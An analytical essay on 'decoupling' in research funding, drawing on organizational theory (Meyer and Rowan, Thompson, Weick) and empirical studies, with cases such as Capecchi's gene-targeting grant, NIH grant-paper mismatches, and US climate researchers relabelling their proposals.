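# Decoupling stated mission from actual research as protection against changing funder priorities

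## What decoupling is, and the two judgements of it

In organizational sociology, decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization formally says it does and what its members actually do. The early examples came from schools and hospitals. Research groups can decouple too, because they depend on funders who have their own aims and sometimes change them. A laboratory can write its proposals in the terms a funder currently favours and continue the work it would have done anyway. Some people think this is a sensible way to keep good research going, while others think it misleads funders and, in time, the field itself.

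The geneticist Mario Capecchi's early career shows why people disagree. In 1980 Capecchi, then at the University of Utah, applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for biomedical research, for a grant covering several projects. One would test whether gene targeting, which swaps a chosen gene in a living cell for an altered copy, could work in mammalian cells. According to the University of Utah's *Capecchi Wins 2007 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, the reviewers doubted that this project would succeed and expected more from his other experiments. He went ahead with it anyway, and the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41* describes him as diverting money from the other projects and putting his funding at risk. When he reapplied in 1984, the reviewers replied, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Researchers now use gene targeting to breed mice with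 human diseases for study.

The accounts do not quite agree. The University of Utah states that the NIH funded all of the projects, in which case Capecchi would have spent the money much as the agency had awarded it. In the Nobel Prize interview *Mario R. Capecchi*, he recalled that the grant "was actually refused with respect to that project", mainly because the reviewers thought it impossible. Both accounts could be true if the agency paid out a single sum and treated the reviewers' doubts as advice. In either case, he had told the NIH what he wanted to try, unlike a laboratory that hides its real programme.

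But if he did divert the money, two people could agree on what happened in the laboratory and still judge him differently. An admirer would say that the reviewers were wrong, that Capecchi was right, and that biology gained a major technique because he had room to ignore them. A critic would answer that a public agency had chosen certain experiments over others, that he overrode its choice without authority, and that nobody would defend him if the project had failed.

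### How Meyer and Rowan explain the gap

The standard theory of decoupling comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which separates an organization's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure consists of departments, posts and programmes, plus the stated goals and policies that explain how they fit together. For a research group, the nearest equivalents are its mission statement and grant proposals. Earlier theorists, following Max Weber, had assumed that organizations create formal structures because complicated work needs coordinating. But field researchers kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and evaluations too vague to guide anyone. If formal structure does not direct the work, organizations must have another reason to keep elaborating it.

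Meyer and Rowan's explanation is legitimacy. Modern societies share beliefs about what a proper organization contains. The two sociologists call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted, whether or not anyone has shown that following them improves results. For example, a company's econometric analyses will reassure its investors even if no one reads or believes them. Organizations that adopt the expected elements get loans and donations more easily and are harder to accuse of negligence. Much of this legitimacy depends on wording. "Affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services," Meyer and Rowan write, and they add that leaders in such settings need to understand "changing fashions and governmental programs".

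The expected elements then get in the way of the work. Because they are general, they may not suit particular situations, as when a curriculum set by government does not suit the pupils in a classroom. They also conflict with one another, since different outsiders expect different things. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses to these problems and find a drawback in each. An organization that refuses the expected elements loses a source of support. One that conforms rigidly and cuts itself off from outsiders soon cannot manage its dealings with them. If it admits openly that its structure does not suit the work, it undermines its own legitimacy, and if it promises reform, it concedes that the present structure is no good. The last two responses are the candid ones, and the theory predicts that they lose an organization support. This is a problem for anyone who would simply advise researchers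 to tell funders the truth.

Decoupling lets an organization look conventional to outsiders while its actual work varies with circumstances. Managers leave the work to professionals and do not inspect it closely. They avoid collecting figures that would show how well it is going, and they state goals vaguely. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals undertake to treat patients, not to cure them. Staff sort out practical problems among themselves.

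Decoupled organizations replace inspection with what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith". People assume that everyone is doing the job their title describes, and they overlook signs to the contrary. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies also accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because doing so is more stable for them than checking. Meyer and Rowan hold that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since people who commit themselves to the façade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of the research that followed, say more bluntly that decoupled organizations must avoid close inspection "or else they are exposed as frauds".

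Much of the difference between those two descriptions is in what the outsiders have agreed to. The overseers of Meyer and Rowan's schools have more or less agreed not to look at what the schools actually do. Donors who read a proposal and believe it have made no such agreement, so the theory's reassurance about good faith does not automatically apply to them.

Meyer and Rowan's article reports no new data. It takes from earlier field studies the finding that formal rules and practice often diverge, and it illustrates the rest of its argument with familiar facts about schools, hospitals and firms. The claims that conformity improves an organization's chances of survival, and that organizations decouple because close coordination would expose conflicts, are numbered propositions that Meyer and Rowan leave for others to test. They suggest, for instance, an experiment on whether banks lend more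 to firms whose plans include econometric projections. They decline to judge whether decoupled organizations serve society well. They write that such structures may shelter ineffective work, or may serve larger purposes in the long run by holding people to them. Four decades later, Boxenbaum and Jonsson still described decoupling as a core idea that had received limited attention, though they saw this beginning to change.

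In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling chiefly protects an organization's formal structure, which stays respectable because nobody compares it with results. A researcher who defends decoupling wants something closer to the reverse, to protect the work from the people who read the stated mission, and that idea has a different origin.

### Buffering and loose coupling

The sociologist James D. Thompson had set out this idea ten years earlier. Nickols (2019), in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, gives the wording: organizations acting rationally "seek to seal off their core technologies from environmental influences". The core technology is the activity that makes the product, and Thompson mostly had a factory's assembly line in mind. Lynn (2005), in *Organizational Buffering*, describes three layers. Specialists at the edge, such as buyers and lawyers, watch for changes outside and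 absorb some of them by stockpiling and forecasting. Managers in the middle control how fast the remaining changes travel inward, so that a shock reaches the assembly line as a manageable adjustment. Thompson called this buffering. In research, it means keeping outside demands away from the core work, which is the experiments and the thinking, while the person who writes the grant proposals works at the edge.

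Buffering in Thompson's sense, such as keeping a full warehouse, does not require deceiving anyone. Lynn counts financial endowments among the buffers that can keep an organization to its goals, but notes that many scholars regard the kind of buffering Meyer and Rowan describe as concealment. Decoupling is therefore one of several ways to buffer, and anyone who defends it has to explain why a group could not use a more open one.

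Thompson reached these claims by reasoning, and Miner, in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, describes Thompson's 59 numbered propositions as conceptual. Later tests gave them uneven support. Lynn found only five published studies that directly examined whether buffering softens turbulence, and the three closest to Thompson's ideas had mixed results. One found school systems better buffered than oil producers, the opposite of what Thompson expected. Another found that firms that owned successive stages of their production outperformed rivals because buffering kept their knowledge accurate for longer. That result is encouraging for a laboratory working on a slow problem, but a firm that owns several factories is only loosely comparable to a laboratory with a misleading proposal. Lynn also describes a harmful form of buffering, in which a unit stays orderly inside but stops noticing changes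 outside.

The remaining idea, loose coupling, comes from a 1976 article on schools by the organizational psychologist Karl Weick. His later *Loose Coupling* (Weick, 1988) traces it to a February 1975 workshop on the gap between how theorists described organizations and how organizations ran. The US National Institute of Education convened the workshop (and also supported Meyer and Rowan's work). Weick proposed that the parts of an organization often have only weak and infrequent ties to one another. The management site Leading Sapiens (2024) quotes a definition in which one part affects another suddenly, occasionally, negligibly, indirectly or eventually. Some influence remains in each case, so a laboratory that follows its stated mission slowly and faintly is still loosely coupled to it. The laboratory has decoupled if the mission has no bearing on its work.

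Weick paired each advantage of loose coupling with a liability. In the extracts that Resilience's *Transition and loosely coupled systems* (2010) reprints, loose coupling makes an organization less likely to have to respond to each small change around it, but also less likely to be able to. A laboratory that can ignore a donor's passing enthusiasm can also ignore a donor's discovery. Weick also suggested that loosely coupled systems preserve more unusual solutions, which serve as "cultural insurance" for times of radical change. This is probably the best general reason for wanting some research to be independent of its funders' priorities, because if every group works on what funders currently favor, the field may lose approaches that it will need later. However, this reason does not identify which approaches to protect, and Weick offered these functions only as possibilities. By 1988 Weick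 had observed that the article had drawn "more discussion and less research" than rival ideas of the same years. *The Looseness of Loose Coupling*, a later review of 209 articles on universities, found that scholars often took the concept for granted.

### What the protective argument has to add

Defenders of decoupling argue that it protects good research. In their view, good research is slow, and funders' priorities change faster than hard problems can be solved. A group that describes its work in whatever terms funders currently favor keeps its funding and staff while it continues working on the same problem.

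Even if decoupling protects a laboratory's income, as Meyer and Rowan's proposition about survival implies, it does not follow that decoupling leads to good research, since an organization can survive for decades on poor work. That conclusion also requires that the funder's shift is a fashion, that the protected work is better than what the funder wants instead, and that the protection holds.

A funder fashion is a change in what a funder favours that does not follow from new evidence about which research is worth doing. Funders do change their minds because of a new director or a rival's announcement, but also because a line of work has stalled or a problem has become urgent. A researcher about to lose a grant will find it hard to tell the two kinds of change apart, and has a strong incentive to call the change a fashion. Capecchi's reviewers made a technical judgement that his experiment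 would not work, which was a mistake but not a fashion. Defending him therefore depends entirely on the claim that he knew better than they did.

The premise about the quality of the work requires that researchers know better, and organizational theory gives this little support. Meyer and Rowan hold that behind the façade people respond to practical considerations, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarize as "perceived efficiency concerns". The people doing the work judge what is efficient. Researchers may stay with a problem because they understand it better than any administrator could, but also because they have already built the equipment or enjoy the work. Famous cases are a poor guide, because biographers write about scientists whose gambles succeeded, and a laboratory that diverted a grant and found nothing has good reason to keep quiet.

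Decoupling protects research only while nobody looks closely, and grants come up for renewal. Capecchi had about four years before he had to face the NIH again. A group with a slower problem or a more inquisitive funder could lose its funding before the work was ready. Pressure can also come from inside, since recruits who joined because of the stated mission may expect the group to pursue it. Sociologists have documented recoupling, in which an organization's practice later comes to match what it had been saying. If that happens, decoupling has only postponed the funder's influence.

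Each premise can fail, with different consequences. If new evidence prompted the funder's shift, the gap between stated mission and actual research keeps researchers from learning something they should know. If the protected work is weaker than the alternative, the gap wastes money, and it wastes more the better it protects that work. If the gap fails to protect the work, the group has taken on the risks of misdescribing its research for very little benefit.

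### The case against decoupling

The opposing argument is that decoupling misdirects grants and misleads funders. Funders choose among proposals, so when a group promises one thing and does another, a group that would have done the promised work loses out on the money. The funder also learns the wrong lesson. If the hidden work fails, the funder may conclude that the advertised approach failed; if it succeeds, the advertised approach gets the credit. A funder that learns from such a record will choose worse next time, and its priorities may then seem even more arbitrary to researchers, giving them another reason to decouple. Vague goals and missing performance data protect the organizations Meyer and Rowan describe, but a conscientious funder would need to replace them with clear goals and real data.

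There is also a moral objection. Donors and public agencies are entitled to decide what to support, even if they decide foolishly, and a researcher who changes their decision by misdescribing the work takes that choice away from them.

This argument holds only if the funder believes the description and would act differently on an accurate one. Sometimes neither is true. The overseers Meyer and Rowan describe preferred not to look, and a programme officer may know what a laboratory is doing and approve of it. Nobody has deceived that officer, although the donor whose money the officer hands out may still be mistaken about the work.

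The other half of the argument is that decoupling misleads people about the field. Meyer and Rowan observe that organizations in one industry tend to look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. Anyone who surveys a research field by reading its proposals and mission statements will therefore overcount the work on whatever funders favour. A problem can appear well staffed when hardly anyone is working on it, and a newcomer who might have taken it up chooses another. An organization's own members may be misled too. Meyer and Rowan expect the organizations with the most borrowed structure to display confidence most elaborately, and members who repeat a justification often enough may stop examining it. Historians have debated whether something like this happened to American science under Cold War military funding.

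Decoupling can damage the field even when no funder is deceived. Every programme officer might know about the arrangement while graduate students still take the public documents literally. The damage is not inevitable, because experienced researchers may know privately who does what, and then the documents mislead few people. How far the error spreads depends on who relies on the formal descriptions and has no better source.

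Both positions can be right about the same laboratory, since a gap between its stated mission and its actual research may save valuable work and also deceive the funder. They conflict mainly over the funder's judgement. People who defend decoupling as protection treat that judgement as noise, while opponents treat it as information, or at least as a decision that belongs to the funder.

### Curiosity, catastrophe and the order of the questions

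The temptation to decouple is strongest in curiosity-driven research, where people choose questions because they seem deep or puzzling, with no use in mind. Someone might study how a neural network, a program that learns from examples, stores a fact, because it is strange that it can. A proposal normally has to offer more than curiosity. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, proposals have often used existential-risk framing, which justifies research by its expected effect on the chance of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The researcher writes that understanding networks better will one day help engineers notice when a powerful system is dangerous. That may be true, and the researcher may believe it, even if it isn't why they chose the problem.

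In such a case the laboratory may be doing exactly what its proposal describes. Only the motive differs, and that alone is not decoupling in the sense used so far, which concerns what people do. A funder who wants the result might reasonably not care why anyone produced it. Motive starts to matter when a researcher has to choose between a more interesting experiment and one that would do more to reduce the risk. If the researcher chooses the interesting one and keeps the old justification in the next proposal, the motive has changed what the funder's money pays for.

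Judging a particular gap therefore means answering five questions. Their order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. What kind of gap is it, if there is one? A group may have changed only its description of the work (relabelling), which can be harmless, since one piece of research often has several true descriptions. It may have changed the work itself to suit the funder (redirection). Or it may be keeping up a lasting difference between what it says it does and what it does.
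2. Does the gap protect the work? This takes in all three premises: whether the funder is following a fashion, whether the sheltered research is better than what the funder wants, and whether the shelter lasts long enough to matter.
3. Does the funder believe something false because of the gap, and would it have decided differently with an accurate account?
4. Do other people in the field, newcomers especially, rely on the false description when they choose what to work on or what to support?
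5. Could the group get the same protection openly, for instance from a funder willing to pay for work without a promised use?

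## Finding out what kind of gap there is

Anyone who suspects a gap should compare four things: what the group proposed, what it did according to its logs or publications, what the researchers tell their colleagues, and what they would have done without the grant. The first two can establish that a mismatch exists, and proposals and papers are the easiest evidence to obtain. The other two are needed to explain the mismatch, because several quite different kinds of behaviour, some of them honest, can produce it.

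### What each record can and cannot show

A proposal shows what applicants told the funder, but it is weaker evidence of what they intended, because they wrote it to win a competition. In 1921 the German biochemist Otto Warburg reportedly applied for funding with the single sentence "I require 10,000 marks" and received all of it. Serrano Velarde (2018) retells this story in *The Way We Ask for Money* and analyses 80 successful proposals that chemists and political scientists sent to the same German agency between 1975 and 2005. As competition for the money rose in the 1990s, applicants became much more concerned with arguing that their projects would succeed. In her account, they write an idealized version of the project for both the agency and an anonymous reviewer from their own field. Unlike Warburg's single sentence, a modern proposal makes many statements that the work may later contradict.

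Applicants also have to make claims they cannot justify, as Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021) argue in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*. They point out that most funders require detailed timelines, milestones and expected results, although the course of research is notoriously hard to predict. A missed milestone is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, much weaker than a false statement about something the applicants already knew, such as who was working on what.

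Sometimes a proposal describes work that is largely finished. In *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, an interview study from New Zealand, several successful applicants felt that they had completed much of the research before applying for funding, because they thought reviewers expected so much preliminary evidence. One said that "you practically have to have half the grant done". When such a group publishes the promised results on time, its papers match its proposal, but the money may have paid for something else, so the match doesn't prove that the group was candid.

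Logs, timesheets and accounts come closer to showing what the grant paid for. Publications are less useful because they leave out most failures and often credit more than one grant. Logs can also mislead, because researchers fill them in themselves, and someone who knows what the funder expects may enter a doubtful week under the expected heading. Accounts can miss a change of project. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons says that a grant's official purpose has little influence on how scientists spend it, except for big experiments and grants with very specific purposes. Scientists may win money for applied work, do some of it, and work on more abstract projects in quiet periods. Theoretical work needs hardly any equipment, so the accounts would show the same salary either way.

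What researchers tell their colleagues can reveal a purpose they left out of the proposal. For *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, Meirmans (2024) organized twelve group sessions with 57 researchers in the Netherlands and Switzerland, who typed most of their answers anonymously because the subject was sensitive. Eighteen comments described researchers tailoring their topics or methods to what they think will win funding. One participant said that researchers sometimes write large proposals to generate income and spend only a small fraction of it on the basic research that interests them. Such comments show that researchers recognize the practice, but not how common it is, since they describe what people do in general and Meirmans recruited partly through personal networks. Scientists who want to seem independent may also play down a funder's influence when talking to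 colleagues, as some have done long afterwards.

The last comparison is with what the researcher would have done without the grant, which has to be estimated. Earlier papers, rejected proposals and what the group does with unrestricted money all help. If the group was already working on the same question under another funder, the new grant probably changed only the description of the work. If it took up the question after the funder announced a programme, the funder probably changed the work itself. Neither inference is safe, because researchers' interests also change without prompting, and many projects would not exist without the money.

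Sociologists have the same difficulty. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, a review of how policy and funding shape research, observe that the few studies of changes in research topic rely mostly on researchers' own accounts. To find out whether funding caused those changes, sociologists would have to observe comparable groups for long periods, which social science budgets did not allow. Someone investigating a single laboratory can at least look at its old proposals.

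### Five kinds of gap

Together the four records can distinguish five situations, only some of which are decoupling.

| Kind of gap | How to recognize it | Is it decoupling? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective emphasis | The proposal is accurate but dwells on the part of the work that the funder likes | No, as long as that part is really under way |
| Relabelling | Successive proposals describe the same continuing work in new terms | Only if the new terms no longer fit the work |
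| Bootlegging | Part of the grant pays for work that appears in neither the proposal nor the reports | Yes, if the group does it from one grant to the next |
| Honest change of direction | The group meant to do the proposed work and changed course because of something it learned or something that happened | No, unless it goes on reporting the old plan |
| Redirection | The group does the proposed work, but chose it because the funder would pay for it | No, because the description and the work agree |

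Relabelling and redirection can produce identical proposals, so telling them apart requires comparing the research with what the group would otherwise have done. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 study in which Leydesdorff and Gauthier compared how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national programmes for priority fields. The Canadians seem to have used the programmes as another source of money for research they were already doing, while the Dutch expanded their specialties in line with the government's priorities. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attributed this to the Netherlands' more integrated research system and to spare resources, such as lump-sum funding, which let Dutch groups add new work. The Canadians needed the programme money to continue their existing research. If this explanation is right, a funder that tries to steer groups already short of money may get little more than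 existing research under new labels.

Redirection is easiest to see where researchers cannot satisfy a condition just by rewording their applications. France permitted research on human embryonic stem cells only if it was likely to enable significant therapeutic advances. According to Brunet and Dubois's comparison with Britain, which Gläser and Laudel summarize, this rule pushed French researchers away from fundamental questions and towards particular diseases and applied questions. The researchers' papers may have matched their applications exactly, in which case anyone who compared only the two would have missed that the rule had changed what a whole field was studying.

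### How physicists adapted to their funders

Grit Laudel, who co-wrote that review, had earlier studied such responses among experimental physicists, who depended more and more on outside grants as university budgets shrank. *The art of getting funded* (Laudel, 2006) uses interviews at Australian and German universities to connect the physicists' funding conditions with how they adapted. Her companion paper, *The 'Quality Myth'*, puts the number of interviews at 45 in Germany and 21 in Australia.

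The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries, which Laudel attributes to different funding conditions, and between top scientists and everyone else. Adaptation affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was, so at least some of the physicists had done more than relabel their work.

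Gläser and Laudel cite several more specific findings from the same study. Some researchers sought money from industry as public funding became scarcer. There were hints that people who could not win grants carried on with low-level research whose results were less valid and reliable. Researchers also bootlegged, which means they used existing grants as cover to pay for the start of new research. They did this because selection panels favour applicants who already have expertise in the topic, so a physicist who wants to enter a new area needs results in it before anyone will fund the work.

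Together with the New Zealand interviews, this suggests a cycle in which each grant pays for the early stages of the next project, and the next proposal then describes work that is already well advanced. Such a group always spends some money on undeclared work, but the funder may eventually receive everything it was promised. This is still bootlegging, but it is milder than taking money for one subject and never working on it.

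Senior researchers may find the cycle easier to sustain. Laudel concludes in the companion paper that competitive funding rewards researchers who are already well funded, and that physicists had limited success in improving their chances by adapting. Someone with several grants can presumably spare a student for an undeclared experiment more easily than someone with one, though this is an inference from her findings. She expects the 2006 results to hold for other expensive fields that have moved from steady institutional money to outside grants. They may hold less well in theoretical subjects, where starting something new takes little more than free time.

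*Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) later sorted responses into four groups. Researchers can try to change the resource environment, adjust how they acquire resources, adjust how they use them, or adapt the content of the research. Selective emphasis and relabelling are ways of acquiring money, bootlegging is a way of using it, and redirection adapts the content. Changing the environment, perhaps by persuading a university to provide more of its own money, need not create a gap. Laudel adds that all of these strategies affect how researchers work and what they study, which is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have changed only the wording. A group that relabels a project may have to run an experiment or two to make the new label true, which takes time from the original question.

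### Why a mismatch does not prove deception

Josie Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists in several countries about how research changes direction after it is funded. In her summary of the results, *Why researchers change direction*, she reports that changes between the award of a grant and publication are common and take many forms. Almost all the scientists mentioned serendipity, and several said that failed experiments had led to something useful. Some changes came from collaborators, who brought new data and ideas, and others from employers, as when institutions moved malaria researchers to work on COVID.

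Many of the scientists who changed course could do so because their funding gave them some protected space, meaning time and resources they controlled. The funder's attitude also mattered. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can only reach a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. One funder might welcome a departure from the proposal that another would consider a breach of terms, so an investigator needs to read the conditions of the grant as well as the proposal. Coburn relies on scientists' recollections, and people may remember a change as a response to evidence when they had wanted to make it all along. Her interviews therefore can't be used to determine whether a particular change was honest, though they do show that honest changes are common.

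Scientists also have a reason to conceal an honest change of direction. In *Navigating the Science System*, Reyes Elizondo and Kaltenbrunner (2024) used 30 focus groups in eight European countries to study what researchers hope to achieve through questionable practices. They argue that a failed experiment can threaten a career when jobs and grants depend closely on results, and that researchers bend the rules, including in grant applications, to reduce that dependence. A group whose first plan failed may therefore keep describing it as on track, and the honest change then starts to become decoupling.

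*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) measured how often published work departs from the NIH grant that paid for it. The NIH, which funded Capecchi, has assigned its grants to standard categories since 2008, including diseases, conditions and areas of research, but it does not categorize the resulting papers. Aslan and colleagues trained a text classifier on the abstracts of already categorized grants, then used it to categorize the papers. They called a category "unexpected" if it applied to a paper but not to its grant. Their sample contained 90,962 grants and about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs.

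In 70% of the pairings, the paper had at least one unexpected category, and on average 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected. Some of the official categories nearly duplicate each other, so Aslan and colleagues merged similar ones into 32 clusters, which lowered the figures to 58% and 33%. Most of the research still overlapped with its official subject, as only 13% of papers (11% with the clusters) had no category in common with the grant.

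The classifier makes mistakes, but not enough to explain the result. When a simulation randomly removed unexpected categories according to how often the classifier wrongly assigned each one, 66% of papers still had at least one, or 55% with the clusters. Aslan and colleagues also had two experts classify a small sample by hand, using a different medical system. The experts agreed on 18 of the 19 pairs in which the first method had found an unexpected disease category. Of the 19 pairs in which it had found none, they found an unexpected category in four pairs, so the method may miss some departures.

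A larger problem is that a result can be unexpected according to the categories without surprising the investigators, as Aslan and colleagues acknowledge. A scientist who studies inflammation in arthritis may know from the start that the findings will apply to heart disease. Papers can also credit several grants. The sample's roughly 716,000 different papers averaged about 1.7 grants each, and a paper that looks off target for one grant may be exactly what another paid for. The measure also misses changes within a category, so a group that promised one cancer experiment and performed a completely different one would not be counted.

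Two other results are relevant to individual cases. Papers were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category when the grant came from a targeted call, in which the NIH sets money aside for a narrowly defined area. This is a correlation, and Aslan and colleagues had expected the opposite, but it doesn't support the idea that a narrow call keeps researchers on the subject. Each additional category on a grant lowered the chance of any mismatch by nearly two percentage points. That is partly arithmetic, because a grant that already covers six subjects leaves fewer for a paper to stray into. For the same reason, applicants can reduce their apparent mismatch by describing their work more broadly, without changing what they do.

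### One log and three proposals

Much can depend on how a plan is worded. In an invented example, a plant biology laboratory spends 100 researcher-weeks on a grant from an agricultural foundation. It spends 25 weeks testing wheat varieties for drought resistance, which is what the foundation cares about, 60 on the general question of how roots sense water, and 15 on administration. The log is accurate, and the laboratory planned this split from the start. It could have described the plan in any of three ways.

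| Wording of the proposal | Comparison with the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Most of our research time will go to how roots sense water. We will also test wheat varieties for drought resistance." | Of the 85 weeks of research, 60 went to roots and 25 to wheat | Honest match |
| "We will test wheat varieties for drought resistance, drawing on our research into how roots sense water." | The group did both, but a reader could not tell that the research on roots would take more than twice as long | Selective account |
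| "We will spend at least 80% of our research time testing wheat varieties for drought resistance." | Wheat took 25 of the 85 weeks, or 29% | False account |

With the third wording, the group is bootlegging most of the research on roots, and if it repeats the claim in successive renewals, it has decoupled. But the proposal and the log are not enough to show this. Suppose the group sincerely intended to spend 80% of its time on wheat, but a fungus destroyed the plants after 25 weeks. The proposal and the log would be the same, yet this would be an honest change of direction, provided the group told the foundation. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the group's internal plans, its messages from the time, or colleagues who remember what it intended.

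The foundation's effect also depends on what the group would have done without the grant. If other money would have paid the same staff to spend all 85 weeks on roots, the foundation redirected 25 of those weeks. If the laboratory would have had no staff, the foundation also made the research on roots possible, whether it meant to or not.

The percentages also depend on how the investigator counts the time. Wheat took 25% of all the paid time but 29% of the research time, and an investigator should decide which figure to use before looking at the log. Suppose also that 10 of the weeks recorded under roots went to experiments on how wheat roots sense water. Counting those weeks as wheat research would be reasonable, and would raise wheat's share of the research time to 41%. The third wording would still be false under any of these counts, while the second would be accurate under all of them,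 so a foundation that wants to know how a group will divide its time has to ask for the proportions.

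## Testing whether the gap protects the work

The plant laboratory's three proposals differed only in wording, and a group that relies on wording alone to protect its research depends on three conditions it doesn't control. The funder has to read descriptions more closely than results, because a programme officer who skims the proposal and studies the papers will soon see what the group is doing. The research has to remain recognizable under another description. The new description also has to stay acceptable for as long as the work needs money, often through several grants.

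Some subjects are easier than others to redescribe for a new funder. Gläser and Serrano Velarde (2018), in *Changing Funding Arrangements and the Production of Scientific Knowledge*, summarize a study of computer scientists in Nairobi and Kampala who used several foreign sources of money to pursue their own research agendas. Their field suited this because it was cheap, its projects could be divided into parts, and its methods could be linked to many other fields. A researcher testing a treatment for one rare disease has fewer ways to describe the work truthfully.

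An invented example illustrates the effect of time. Suppose a problem takes nine years to solve and each grant lasts three years, so the group must win two renewals. If an accurate proposal has a 50% chance of renewal each time, the group has a 25% chance of finishing. If a relabelled proposal has a 70% chance each time, the group has a 49% chance of finishing. Relabelling nearly doubles the group's chance of finishing, but the funder still cuts the work off about half the time.

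### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Scientists would have little reason to relabel their work if they could easily switch to whatever a funder wanted. The best evidence that they can't is *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which uses NIH records to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic.

Myers studied targeted calls in which the NIH typically offers $2 million to $3 million for research on a subject such as brain tumours in children. Scientists can ignore these calls and propose their own ideas in the ordinary competitions, so their decisions show what they are willing to work on. Myers paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the calls, creating more than 20 million pairs. On average, the scientist applied to the call in about one of every 1,800 pairs.

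To measure how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work, Myers used an algorithm from PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, that estimates how likely someone interested in one document is to want another. It gives every topic in a document a weight, multiplies the two documents' weights for each topic, and adds up the products:

Sim(a, b) = Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/fⱼ)

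Here λ grows with the number of times topic j appears in document x, and f is the topic's frequency across all documents. Two documents therefore score as similar when both repeatedly mention a rare topic. Other things being equal, a shared topic found in one in 10,000 documents adds a hundred times as much to the score as a topic found in one in 100.

Scientists overwhelmingly applied to calls that were close to their existing work. The American Economic Association's summary of the results, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that a similarity between work and call in the top percentile had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that a similarity at the 80th percentile had. More money also attracted applicants, but had a much smaller effect.

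Myers compared the two influences to estimate how much funding it takes to change a scientist's topic. On average, it took a fourfold increase in expected funding to get a scientist to propose a project one standard deviation less similar to earlier work. That is a modest change, which Myers illustrates with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The possible next projects, which span two standard deviations, are a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, an article for a general audience, he estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for changing direction by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides.

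Award sizes also suggest that changing topic is hard for scientists. If it were easy, more of them would apply to the targeted calls until these paid no better than ordinary grants. But in one of Myers's comparisons, first-year awards from the calls were about 9% larger than ordinary awards in the same research area and year. Myers acknowledges that part of this difference could reflect some other feature of the calls that scientists dislike.

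The price reflects everything that makes an unfamiliar topic unattractive. Single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000, and specialized training takes years, but some scientists just prefer their current subject. Myers's method can't separate these reasons. It shows that scientists are reluctant to change topics, but not that they are right to stay. The price may be lower in fields that need little equipment.

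A scientist facing such costs can instead describe existing work in the call's terms, which takes a few weeks of writing. The $2 million to $3 million in a targeted call has to be divided among several winners, so each receives far less than the $4 million that would justify a substantial change of direction. Changing direction can also damage a career. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers strayed from their earlier work in millions of papers and patents, and found a "pivot penalty", a steep decline in the impact of the new work as that distance grew.

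Even so, the scientists who won targeted grants changed their research, not just how they described it. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the call's objectives. If the winners had changed only their proposals, their later papers should have been no closer to the call than the losers' were.

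The algorithm's reliance on text weakens this evidence. A scientist who reused the call's vocabulary in a paper would appear to have moved further than they had. This could explain some of the effect but probably not all of it, since journal reviewers would notice an abstract about brain tumours attached to an experiment on something else.

The change did not last. After four to five years, winners were no longer publishing more than losers or working closer to the topic of the NIH call. This gives some support to buffering, since it suggests that a line of research can survive a detour. But the detour used up years of work, and a scientist can make such a detour openly, by doing what the call requires and then returning to the old subject.

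### Climate research under other names

Many American climate researchers have recently tried changing the words they use to describe their work. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal agencies began discouraging language about climate change. This was a change in funder fashion, since it came from an election rather than new evidence.

Grist, a nonprofit climate news organization, searched the titles and abstracts of grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supplies about a quarter of federal research money for universities. The number that mentioned "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, a drop of 83%. (Grist reported 77%, which does not match its counts.) Over the same period, mentions of "extreme weather" rose.

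Grist attributes the fall partly to NSF staff approving fewer climate grants and partly to researchers leaving the phrase out of their proposals. The counts can't show how much each contributed, because they include only successful applications and would also fall if the NSF made fewer grants of every kind. To separate the two causes, someone would have to examine rejected proposals too, or follow the same investigators from 2023 to 2025 and compare the methods they proposed. The rise of "extreme weather" suggests that some climate research continued under another name, though some of those grants may have gone to researchers who already studied storms.

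Trent Ford, the state climatologist for Illinois, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" and "weather variability" in his proposals. He said grants that are obviously about climate change get through "with no problem" if they avoid the phrase. He still uses it when avoiding it would look too obvious to a reviewer. He gave in because losing a grant could mean letting a graduate student go.

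In one case, the NSF itself requested the new wording. Late in Joe Biden's presidency, Ford's team proposed a study of how climate conditions could affect farming in the Midwest, and included a line about consulting a diverse group of farmers. Trump was in office by the time a programme manager reviewed the proposal. The NSF liked the project but asked the team to remove that line and confirm that it would talk to "all American farmers". The team did so, and the NSF approved the grant in April 2025. The NSF's staff knew what the research was and helped it get funded, which bears on whether anyone was misled. The case also suggests that relabelling works best when programme officers are sympathetic, and those officers can be replaced.

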